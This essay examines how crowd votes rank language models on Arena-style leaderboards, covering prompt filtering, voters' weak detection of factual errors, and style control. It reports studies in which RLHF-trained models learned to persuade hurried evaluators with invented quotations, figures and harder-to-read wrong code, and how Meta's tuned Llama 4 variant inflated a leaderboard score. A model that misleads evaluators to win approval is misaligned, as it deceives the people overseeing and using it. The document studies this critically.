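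On Arena, the voter usually knows context that her prompt leaves out, so her vote depends partly on which model's answer happens to fit her situation. Across many voters, such votes measure how well each model's default assumptions fit the people who visit the site. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate GPT-4o's default answers for different kinds of user, and the answers seemed to suit Western, better-off and younger or middle-aged people best. Human ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age and culture (0.65 and 0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28).

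Newer models also win or lose depending on how a prompt describes the user's needs. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite coding problems to suit four imagined users, and LLM judges compare the answers from each user's point of view. For the beginner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won only 3% of comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from the same company, when the problems kept their original wording, but 77% when the wording reflected the beginner's needs. For the advanced user, its win rate fell from 91% to 58%. Rewording that did not personalise the problems barely changed the results. However, no people voted, and two of the three judges were the competing models themselves. Human votes are rarely as lopsided as 97 to 3, so these swings are probably larger than human voters would produce.

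### How many votes do uninformative prompts waste?

Suppose that a fifth of prompts separate two models and that the better model wins 80% of the votes on them. On the other four-fifths, each model wins half. The better model's overall win rate is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56

so a lead of 30 percentage points over an even split has shrunk to 6. On Arena's scale, a gap of about 240 points has shrunk to about 42.

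The number of votes needed to distinguish a win rate p from a tie at the 95% level is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

With p = 0.56, this gives 3.84 × 0.2464 / 0.0036, or about 260 votes. With p = 0.8, the result is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.09, or about 7. The lead is squared in the denominator, so cutting it to a fifth multiplies the required votes by 25. The rest of the difference is because votes vary less when one side usually wins.

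In this example, someone who kept only the separating prompts would discard four-fifths of the votes. They would have to collect about 35 votes to end up with 7, which is still far fewer than the 260 needed when using every prompt.

These are minimums, because the expected result would only just reach the threshold and an unlucky sample would fall short. An 80% chance of detecting the lead requires about 540 votes on the full mix or about 20 on the separating prompts.

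The same formula shows how hard it is to rank today's leaders. The first-place model on the text leaderboard should beat the tenth in about 53.7% of votes, and confirming this lead directly would take nearly 700 votes between the two. Arena can also use each model's results against other opponents, so it doesn't need that many votes for every pair. It waits for at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before listing a model, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Those votes are spread over many opponents, and some are on prompts that hardly test either model.

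### Filtering by difficulty

The simplest filter limits repeated prompts. Many newcomers type a greeting such as "hello", which almost any model can answer. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, capped each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts at 25 appearances, which removed 8.6% of votes. In July 2025, Arena adopted a stricter rule that applies to the most common 0.5% of prompts, up from 0.1%.

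To find prompts that are more demanding, Li and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B label more than a million of them with seven tags:

- specificity, meaning that the prompt asks for a specific output
- domain knowledge
- complexity, such as several components or levels of reasoning
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

Each tag adds one point to the prompt's hardness score. "Hello" scores 0 and "what is cake" scores 1. A request for ten sentences that end with "apple" scores 3, and one for a hydroponic lettuce feed with exact amounts of each nutrient scores 6. Prompts that score at least 6, about 20% of the total in 2024, form the Hard Prompts category. The language model only sorts the prompts, and human votes still decide the ranking.

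Several of the tags address the problems described above. Complex problems are less likely to get two equally good answers, technical questions more often have a right answer, and specific requests leave less for the models to guess. Creativity is an exception, because the better answer to a creative prompt is often a matter of taste.

Counting only votes on hard prompts changed the ranking in 2024. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, performed about as well as an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts in general, but ranked much lower on hard ones. Claude 3 Opus overtook Meta's larger model, Llama-3-70B, on hard prompts.

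In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used the same tags to build Arena-Hard, a fixed test of 500 prompts. They began with 200,000 Arena prompts, removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. After GPT-4-Turbo scored each prompt, they discarded prompts scoring below 6 and topics averaging below 5, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. An LLM judge compares every model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, which costs about $20 per model.

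They also checked whether the tags pick out prompts that separate models. In a sample of 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7, GPT-4's win rate over Llama-2-70b rose with the score. Two other pairs of models showed a similar trend.

A second check used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Li and colleagues compared 250 prompts that had passed their filter with 250 random ones. An LLM judge separated 87% of model pairs on the filtered prompts and 76% on the random ones, counting a pair as separated when the models' margins of error did not overlap. The filtered prompts produced a ranking that correlated 0.92 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.46 for the random prompts. The random prompts separated most pairs of models, but often in a different order from Arena's voters.

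The filters depend on language models to label the prompts correctly. GPT-4-Turbo's labels matched the majority label from three other models about 86% of the time. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* reports 96% accuracy but 67% precision for its creative-writing classifier. This means a third of the prompts the classifier put in that category did not belong there, according to another language model's labels. Accuracy was high because most prompts are not creative writing and are easy to rule out.

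### What does a filtered ranking leave out?

A filtered set of prompts no longer represents what people ask. Arena-Hard contains only English requests, though other languages made up nearly a quarter of Arena's prompts in January 2024. It also draws equally from common and rare topics and favours technical problems. A model could therefore climb the Arena-Hard ranking while becoming worse at suggesting films or continuing a conversation.

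Models have different strengths. In Arena's analysis by category, OpenAI's o1-mini did well on mathematics and hard prompts but poorly on creative writing, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro excelled at creative writing and was weaker at coding. Most category rankings were still fairly similar, so the choice of category matters more for some models than for others.

The unfiltered ranking also reflects a particular mix of prompts. LMSYS expected its users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may differ from those of people who use language models at work. Scale Labs used the job titles on résumés to classify the people who wrote 108,176 prompts on Showdown, another voting platform, and found that language model use differed by profession. Arena's mix has also changed over time. The share of hard prompts grew after the launch in 2023 and was higher during the school year, when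 students may have been asking about homework.

Arena now offers rankings at several levels of difficulty. In November 2025, about a third of prompts counted as hard, and only 5.5% fell into the new Expert category. Arena also introduced eight leaderboards for occupational fields, such as law and government or medicine and healthcare. It still shows the overall ranking by default. That ranking has moved toward harder questions since May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from battles that interrupt ordinary chats.

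The Expert filter, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 85 points, lowered other models' scores. In LMArena's comparison, the Gemma models, Google's small open models, scored an average of 48 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones, and the largest drop was 70. If two models were tied on general prompts and one gained 85 points while the other lost 70, the first would be expected to win 71% of votes between them on expert prompts. Some of the most extreme changes are probably partly due to chance, because the expert scores are based on far fewer votes.

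Keeping only 5.5% of the votes makes margins of error about 4.3 times as wide, because they shrink with the square root of the number of votes. The gap between two models must therefore grow more than fourfold before the expert votes can separate them more clearly than the full set. The hard category keeps a third of the votes, so the gap only has to grow about 1.7 times. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 grew 21-fold, from 5 points to 105, so the expert votes easily separate them more clearly. If two models differ by 20 points on general prompts and 40 on expert prompts, the full set still ranks them with more certainty, though the expert set may be the better guide for someone who asks expert questions.

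## Do voters notice factual errors?

Checking two answers takes much longer than reading them and picking one. In LMSYS's 2024 validation, graduate students who looked facts up needed three to five minutes per battle. Arena voters aren't told to do the same, and they see the models' names after voting however carefully they chose. Four minutes of checking for every vote on the text leaderboard would have taken more than 600,000 hours, or about 300 years of full-time work.

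Even in five minutes, a voter can only partly check a pair of answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind paid crowdworkers to research single sentences from Gemini's answers and judge whether each was accurate. The workers averaged about 25 sentences an hour, and their individual judgments were right 75% of the time. At that pace, checking ten sentences in each of two answers would take about 48 minutes.

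Most voters probably spend far less time. Surge AI says Arena's users decide after two seconds, but gives no measurements to support this. Even MedArena's clinicians cast about half their votes in under 55 seconds, which leaves time to look up one or two claims at most.

Paying people does not guarantee that they read closely either. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowdworkers' judgements of summaries. They screened the workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be simple and visible. Only 24% of the workers passed it, while the language models Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with potentially subjective judgements.

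### What crowdworkers miss

A factual error may not affect a vote because the voter didn't notice it or didn't mind it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied both possibilities in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets.

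One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error: refusing a reasonable request, going off topic, ignoring formatting instructions, repetition, self-contradiction, misstating the material in the request (which the researchers called inconsistency), factual error, bad grammar, harmful content and overstepping a chatbot's role. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important.

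Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts a text's score from the errors marked in it. The weight on each type of error estimates how much the score drops when that error is present. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller weights, and four rare types had a weight of zero.

The scorers may have cared more about factual errors than the low weight suggests. If the first group missed most of the errors, the regression treated many inaccurate texts as accurate, and the estimated penalty would be too small. A second experiment showed that crowdworkers did miss many errors.

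For that experiment, five models wrote 1,500 new texts. They wrote some with a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language or to use complex language, and the rest with no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked the errors as before. To estimate the true error rates, the three researchers also carefully labelled 300 examples for each error type. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer.

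| Tone of the text | Texts that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Texts that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone of a text became more assertive, the researchers marked more factual errors and the crowdworkers marked fewer. Crowdworkers marked errors more than half as often as the researchers in cautious texts, about a fifth as often in texts with no special tone, and less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious texts contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowdworkers also missed more inconsistencies in assertive texts, where their rate was 17 percentage points below the researchers', compared with 6 points below in cautious texts.

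The instructions told the crowdworkers to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. But they earned 60p per pair of texts and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for up to ten types of error. LMSYS's students took at least that long on average just to choose the better answer.

To check that the crowdworkers weren't clicking at random, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated it below the other text more than 97% of the time. However, they also marked these misplaced texts as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt. Their general impression seems to have influenced their judgement of individual errors, as it did for the crowdworkers who scored news summaries in SummEval.

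Assertive texts also got better overall scores. A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each text was, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality scores. The correlation for complexity was 0.53. People may call a text assertive because they already think it is good, so the correlation alone does not show that tone raises scores. The cautious instruction produced the lowest-rated texts, which gives some further support for an effect of tone, but the instruction may also have made the texts less useful.

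The researchers labelled 300 texts, only about 50 to 60 in each tone, so the rise they found in the error rate, from 12.5% to 24.6%, could be due to chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive texts is too large to be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their labels as a useful estimate, not an unbiased standard.

All the raters were paid, and they judged long-outdated models' answers to other people's prompts, so the error rates may not apply to crowd voters.

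### Accuracy and votes on Arena

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied real crowd votes from 128,317 English-language battles in mid-2024 and mid-2025. They had GLM 5.2, a low-cost language model, score every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. A 10 meant that every checkable claim was right and any code would run, while a 6 or 7 allowed for a minor error or an unsupported claim.

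When the two answers had different accuracy scores, the more accurate one won 58% of the time, counting each tie as half a win and leaving out "both are bad" votes. When the scores fell into different groups, defined as low (0 to 3), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), the more accurate answer won 64% of the time. Crowd votes therefore contain some information about accuracy, but a single vote is a weak guide to it.

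These percentages also reflect other differences between the answers, since a model that gets more facts right may also write more clearly. To separate these effects, Fradkin and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model, related to Bradley-Terry, that includes accuracy, length, formatting, tone and which language model wrote the answer. It gives each accuracy score a loss, L, relative to a perfect answer. L works like a gap between two Bradley-Terry scores, so the same formula converts it into the perfect answer's chance of beating an answer that has that accuracy score but is otherwise alike. The table gives the results for an average voter and prompt, again leaving out "both are bad" votes.

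| Accuracy score of the imperfect answer | Estimated loss, L | Chance that the perfect answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |

Voters usually reject an answer that is badly wrong, but they barely penalise a small error, and other features, such as length, can easily outweigh it. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one wins 60% of the time. Together, the two estimates imply that a longer answer with a score of 7 would win slightly more than half its votes against a shorter, perfect one.

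Some bad errors are easy to see, so the steep losses at the bottom of the scale don't prove that voters check facts. One answer, which scored 5, said that China's college entrance exam usually takes place on the last weekend of June, then gave 7 and 8 June as the dates for both 2023 and 2024. A careful reader could spot the contradiction without looking anything up. Another answer, which scored 0, claimed to be based on watching a video and gave an invented time for a baseball player's turn at bat. The person who asked would have to watch the video to find the right time. The scale doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error, so it can't show how many of the less obvious ones voters catch.

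The accuracy scores are also uncertain. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, put 81% of answers in the same group as GLM 5.2 did (a kappa of 0.60), but only 46% of those GLM had placed in the middle group. Random scoring mistakes would make voters look less sensitive to accuracy than they are. But if GLM and the voters missed the same plausible errors, voters would look better at catching errors than they are.

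Voters also seem to differ widely in how much accuracy affects their choices. In the main version of the model, 16% of them give it no weight. A version with three groups predicted held-out votes better. In it, 35% of voters gave accuracy almost no weight, 48% gave it roughly a fifth of the average weight, and 17% gave it 5.3 times the average. The last group therefore accounts for about 90% of the total weight on accuracy (0.17 × 5.3 ≈ 0.9). This would make sense if most people vote after a quick read and a minority know the answer or look it up. Fradkin and colleagues did not follow individual voters from one battle to the next, so the 17% could be particular people or occasions when any voter takes more care.

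People say they care about accuracy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 crowdworkers from 75 countries described how they wanted AI to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, mentioned by 49% of the crowdworkers. The next most common was a friendly and caring manner, mentioned by 23%.

The researchers then fact-checked 50 of the participants' conversations with language models, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Most conversations were about advice, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is too small to give a useful rate for either finding, but it shows what kinds of error people faced.

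Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors. Two concerned health, and one of those understated deaths from pregnancy in the United States. Some were false statistics that reputable sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had repeated, so a quick search might have seemed to confirm them.

One user's expert knowledge of Italian comics helped them test the model until it made something up. Another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. Lack of time to check did not cause this mistake, and a search engine might not have prevented it.

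### Does training on approval make errors harder to spot?

Developers use human preferences to train models as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If people overlook errors in confident answers, this process could train a model to give convincing but incorrect answers.

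*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this possibility. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They gave 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and paid them twice as much for a right decision as for a wrong one.

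Training raised the share of the model's answers that evaluators accepted by 9.4 percentage points, but it barely changed how many were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. The trained model often backed its wrong answers with invented quotations and figures. One evaluator gave invented statistics as a reason for agreeing with an answer.

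The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Within the time limit, evaluators could search the passage for evidence but could not read it all. Even before training, they misjudged 41% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in programming. They trained a model by rewarding it when its code passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% before the training to 47.9% after. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the students' own tests.

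A later review of the code casts doubt on whether normal training would do this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models for the reading task did not receive the passages, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. The language model received just the beginning of each passage during training, and in 86% to 88% of cases that part lacked the information needed to answer the question. In reruns of the original set-up, the model learned to give the same choice, A or B, almost every time.

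Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model, full passages and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement seems to come from access to the evidence. The reviewers also found that the programming experiment had cut off around a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun that experiment.

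They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators either, so we don't know whether people would find the improved model's remaining errors easier or harder to spot. The original results are still good evidence that hurried people accept many wrong answers from a model that has learned to argue persuasively, but weak evidence that well-designed training produces such a model. The flaw in the experiment does resemble a real problem with votes, because a voter who can't see the source of an answer lacks the information needed to check it, just as the reward model did when it wasn't given the passage.

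Hosking and colleagues found hints of a related effect. At the same level of perceived quality, answers from Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than those from Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores in a different way. The two models differed in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

### Can fact-checking aids help?

If checking facts is too slow for voters, a platform could do some of it for them. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. Unaided crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

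The researchers ran the fact-checker many times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the crowdworkers' majority. People could help most with these sentences, so the researchers tested nine forms of assistance on them.

The only form that significantly improved overall accuracy was a list of search results with selected quotations and no verdict. It raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly. On sentences the fact-checker had misjudged, accuracy went from 61.5% to 64.0%, which could easily be chance. The quotations could be useful even when the fact-checker had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

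Showing the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict as well had a larger effect. Raters reached 84% to 86% accuracy when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, even though the researchers had warned raters in several places that the aid could mislead them. Showing two opposing cases, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", had no noticeable effect on accuracy. Search results without selected quotations made little difference.

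The most accurate method was to accept the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise use the majority verdict of several people who had seen the quotations. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the people had no aid and 87.7% for the fact-checker alone.

In a later round with raters from the same pool, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. Unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%, an improvement Jain and colleagues attribute to practice. More time may have helped too, since raters in the last round completed only about 13 sentences an hour, roughly half the original rate. Most crowd voters are probably closer to the inexperienced raters, so the quotations might still help them.

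Another experiment supports showing people the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants checked claims with the help of an AI system. They relied most on the evidence, whether or not the system explained its answer, and used explanations as clues to where the system might be unreliable. They also engaged with sources much more when the evidence appeared next to the answer than when they were given the usual links.

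AI-written critiques are another option, but they can also mislead. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out errors in other models' code, did better than individual people, but according to a review by Jain and colleagues, people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also describe a trade-off between finding more errors and inventing fewer.

Critiques can be valuable when the reviewer has the time and skill to reject false alarms. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, and the researchers checked each suggestion, finding inconsistencies in 128 summaries, or about a quarter. They did this themselves because they considered the work too difficult for crowdworkers, and even they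 could not settle every case.

One could also give the tools to an LLM judge instead of to people. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a judge that can search the web and run code before choosing between two answers. With the tools, its choices matched the known correct ones more often in many, but not all, tests of long factual answers, mathematics and code.

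A public platform could also ask voters to look for errors before they vote. Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers mark the errors in texts before scoring them, and had other people give only an overall score. The crowdworkers' scores followed the marked errors more closely. But this helps only with errors that people find, and the crowdworkers missed most of the factual ones.

None of these aids makes checking quick. In Jain and colleagues' tests on difficult sentences, raters averaged about 14 sentences an hour across the aided and unaided groups. A verdict is the fastest aid to read, but if every voter sees the same wrong verdict, many will make the same mistake, and combining their votes will not remove it.

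## What do voters reward besides correctness?

Voters who don't check the answers may choose between them by differences they can see at a glance, such as length, lists and bold text. If better models also tend to write longer and tidier answers, picking those answers is a sensible shortcut because it is quick and more accurate than guessing. The shortcut stops working once developers learn to add length and formatting without improving the content.

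Voters may rely more on presentation as models improve. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke describes asking about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India and getting two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points. Goedecke could not say which was better. Early models often got confused, which made weak answers easier to spot, but a voter with two competent answers may have little to go on except presentation. Goedecke adds that voters don't have to use the answers they compare, whereas someone debugging a program will settle on the model that fixes it fastest.

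### How style control works

To measure how much presentation matters, researchers have to separate it from everything else that makes a model popular. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS proposed a method for this called style control. It accounts for an answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headings, list items and bold phrases it contains.

The first step is to count each feature in both answers and calculate the relative difference:

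d = (count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the answers' combined length. A 20-token gap gives a d of about 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

The next step is to rescale d so that one unit equals one standard deviation across all battles. This puts the four features on a common scale. The rescaled differences, z₁ to z₄, then go into the Bradley-Terry formula, each with its own coefficient, γ:

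P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

A computer fits the models' scores and the four coefficients together. This can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because the length of the model's answers varies from prompt to prompt. If two models meet many times and each does better when its own answer is longer, the fit attributes that part of the result to length. Setting every z to zero leaves the ordinary formula with the adjusted scores, which compares the models with style held equal.

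Suppose model A writes 600 tokens and model B writes 200, so d is 400 / 800 = 0.5. If the standard deviation of d is 0.25, z is 2. LMSYS estimated γ for length at 0.249, so the extra length adds about 0.50 to A's score. If B's adjusted score is 0.30 higher than A's, a lead of 52 points on Arena's scale, A's net advantage is −0.30 + 0.50 = 0.20, and A wins 55% of the votes. With answers of equal length, A would win 43%. If the models always differed in length by about this much, a ranking without style control would put A about 34 points ahead of B.

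LMSYS estimates that an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes against one from an equally strong model, somewhat less than the 60% that Fradkin and colleagues found when they also controlled for accuracy. LMSYS's coefficients for formatting were much smaller, between 0.019 and 0.031, and none would raise the win rate in an even contest above 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so most of the apparent benefit of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

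Before the adjustment, five models shared sixth place. Afterwards, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fell to ninth, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to eleventh and xAI's Grok-2-mini to eighteenth.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues at the platform added emoji and tone to the formula. They used a language model to label the tone of each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their votes against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones, but those win rates also reflect which models write cheerfully. When the formula accounted for the model, length and formatting, no tone had a coefficient larger than 0.043 in either direction, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emoji was practically zero.

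### What style control can't separate

Voters may reward a longer answer for its content as well as its style, for example because it covers a case that the shorter one missed. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where one answer explains its steps. The explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it better. The length coefficient combines the effect of length itself with the effect of the better content, so style control removes some of the credit that the model earned for the explanation.

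An adjusted score estimates how a model would do if its answers matched its opponent's in length and formatting, but a model can't always match a shorter answer without leaving out something useful. Adjusting for any other feature that good answers tend to have creates the same problem.

A single coefficient also averages over different tasks. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style had different effects on its search leaderboard, where answers usually come with citations. It made ordinary Bradley-Terry scores the default for that leaderboard while it studied the difference.

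### Which features still matter when the others are held fixed?

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Compar:IA, an Arena-like voting site that the French government launched in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes that favoured one side, covering 116 models. They measured only the text that users could see when voting.

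After the researchers controlled for the other features and for which model wrote each answer, bold text, length and varied vocabulary were still associated with winning, but lists were not. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than its opponent. The last column uses a slightly smaller set of votes.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting held fixed | With length and language also held fixed |
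|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

These are changes in odds, and the corresponding changes in win rate are smaller. An 11% rise in the odds turns an even contest into a 52.6% win rate, and a 16.8% rise turns it into 53.9%. But if these associations reflect real effects, an answer one standard deviation higher in bold text, headings and length would win about 56% of votes. That is a 43-point advantage, and only 26 points separated first place from tenth on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

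The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more bold text and more lists, so the estimate for one feature measured alone partly reflects the others. The figure for length probably understates its importance, because the full formula also includes the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls automatically as a text grows, so it captures part of the association with length. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading the estimates for length, lists and headings as separate effects. Their figures are also not directly comparable with LMSYS's, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference between the answers, not the relative one.

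Extra length helped far more when answers were short. A one-standard-deviation increase in length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones. This fits the idea that a very brief answer often leaves out something the reader wanted, and that padding a long one adds little.

Vocabulary variety had the largest association, but this may reflect an answer's content rather than its style. The measure was the share of distinct words within a sliding window of 50 words, which hardly depends on an answer's total length. An answer full of specific names and technical terms would score well, but so would one that merely avoided repetition. Leaving out capitalised words, to exclude most names, reduced the association only to 13.3%. Specific content could still account for some of that remaining association.

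Bold text also mattered much less in longer conversations. With everything else held fixed, it raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when the user voted after one question and by 3.1% when the user voted after more than one. The figure for vocabulary variety barely changed. People may rely less on visual cues once they have seen more of each model's behavior. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ from those who vote after one question.

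### Are adjusted rankings closer to capability?

Holding all the measured features fixed moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, while OpenAI's more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. In the live site's July 2026 rankings, which use a different adjustment and set of votes, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

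Expecting GPT-5.3 to lead isn't independent evidence for the adjusted ranking, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven measures of capability that don't rely on votes. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

The adjustments usually weakened the correlation between the rankings and measured capability. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and covered 38 of the models, the correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it fell from 0.75 to 0.74 and then to 0.66. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures. The full adjustment lowered it on six and raised it on a programming test that covered only ten of the models.

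All of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the seven results are not independent, because many of the same models appear in several of them. The broad index did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it could not be used to check the two most striking moves on the live site. These tests also concentrate on science, mathematics and programming, and a ranking could become a better guide to the accuracy of everyday answers without matching the test scores more closely. Still, Compar:IA turns style control on by default, and this study, whose first author works for Compar:IA, found no evidence that this makes the ranking a better measure of capability.

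One possible reason is that stronger models format more. Across the 116 models, average use of bold text, lists and headings had a correlation of 0.60 with the raw score. But the raw scores come from the votes themselves, so this correlation would also appear if voters simply liked formatting. The adjustment lowered models' scores almost exactly in proportion to their formatting, with a correlation of −0.98, regardless of why they formatted more.

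### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta's release of the open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed how much a developer could gain by tuning a model for voters. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported an LMArena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model Meta released for download. The experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

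LMArena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online noted in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised models.

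LMArena then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder pointed out that score differences between neighbouring models were often small, so the drop of 30 places exaggerates the gap. The released Maverick was also fairly capable. On the capabilities index in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, it ranked 15th of the 101 models that Epoch tracked at the time.

Style control moved the experimental version down only three places, leaving it well above the released model. Some of the remaining gap may have come from features that the adjustment did not cover. The experimental version fell further when Chen and colleagues added tone and emoji to the adjustment. The two models may also have differed in substance, so the gap can't be treated as a measure of style alone.

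LMArena promised to update its policies after the episode. In September 2025 it began marking a score as preliminary if people had voted on the model anonymously before its release, until enough new votes came in. By April 2026, Arena also required developers who wanted a model ranked shortly before its general release to confirm in writing that the version on the site was identical to the one they intended to release. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

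These rules make it more likely that the model people voted on is the one they can use. Developers can still tune the released model to win votes, or privately test several variants first.

### Is style part of what people want?

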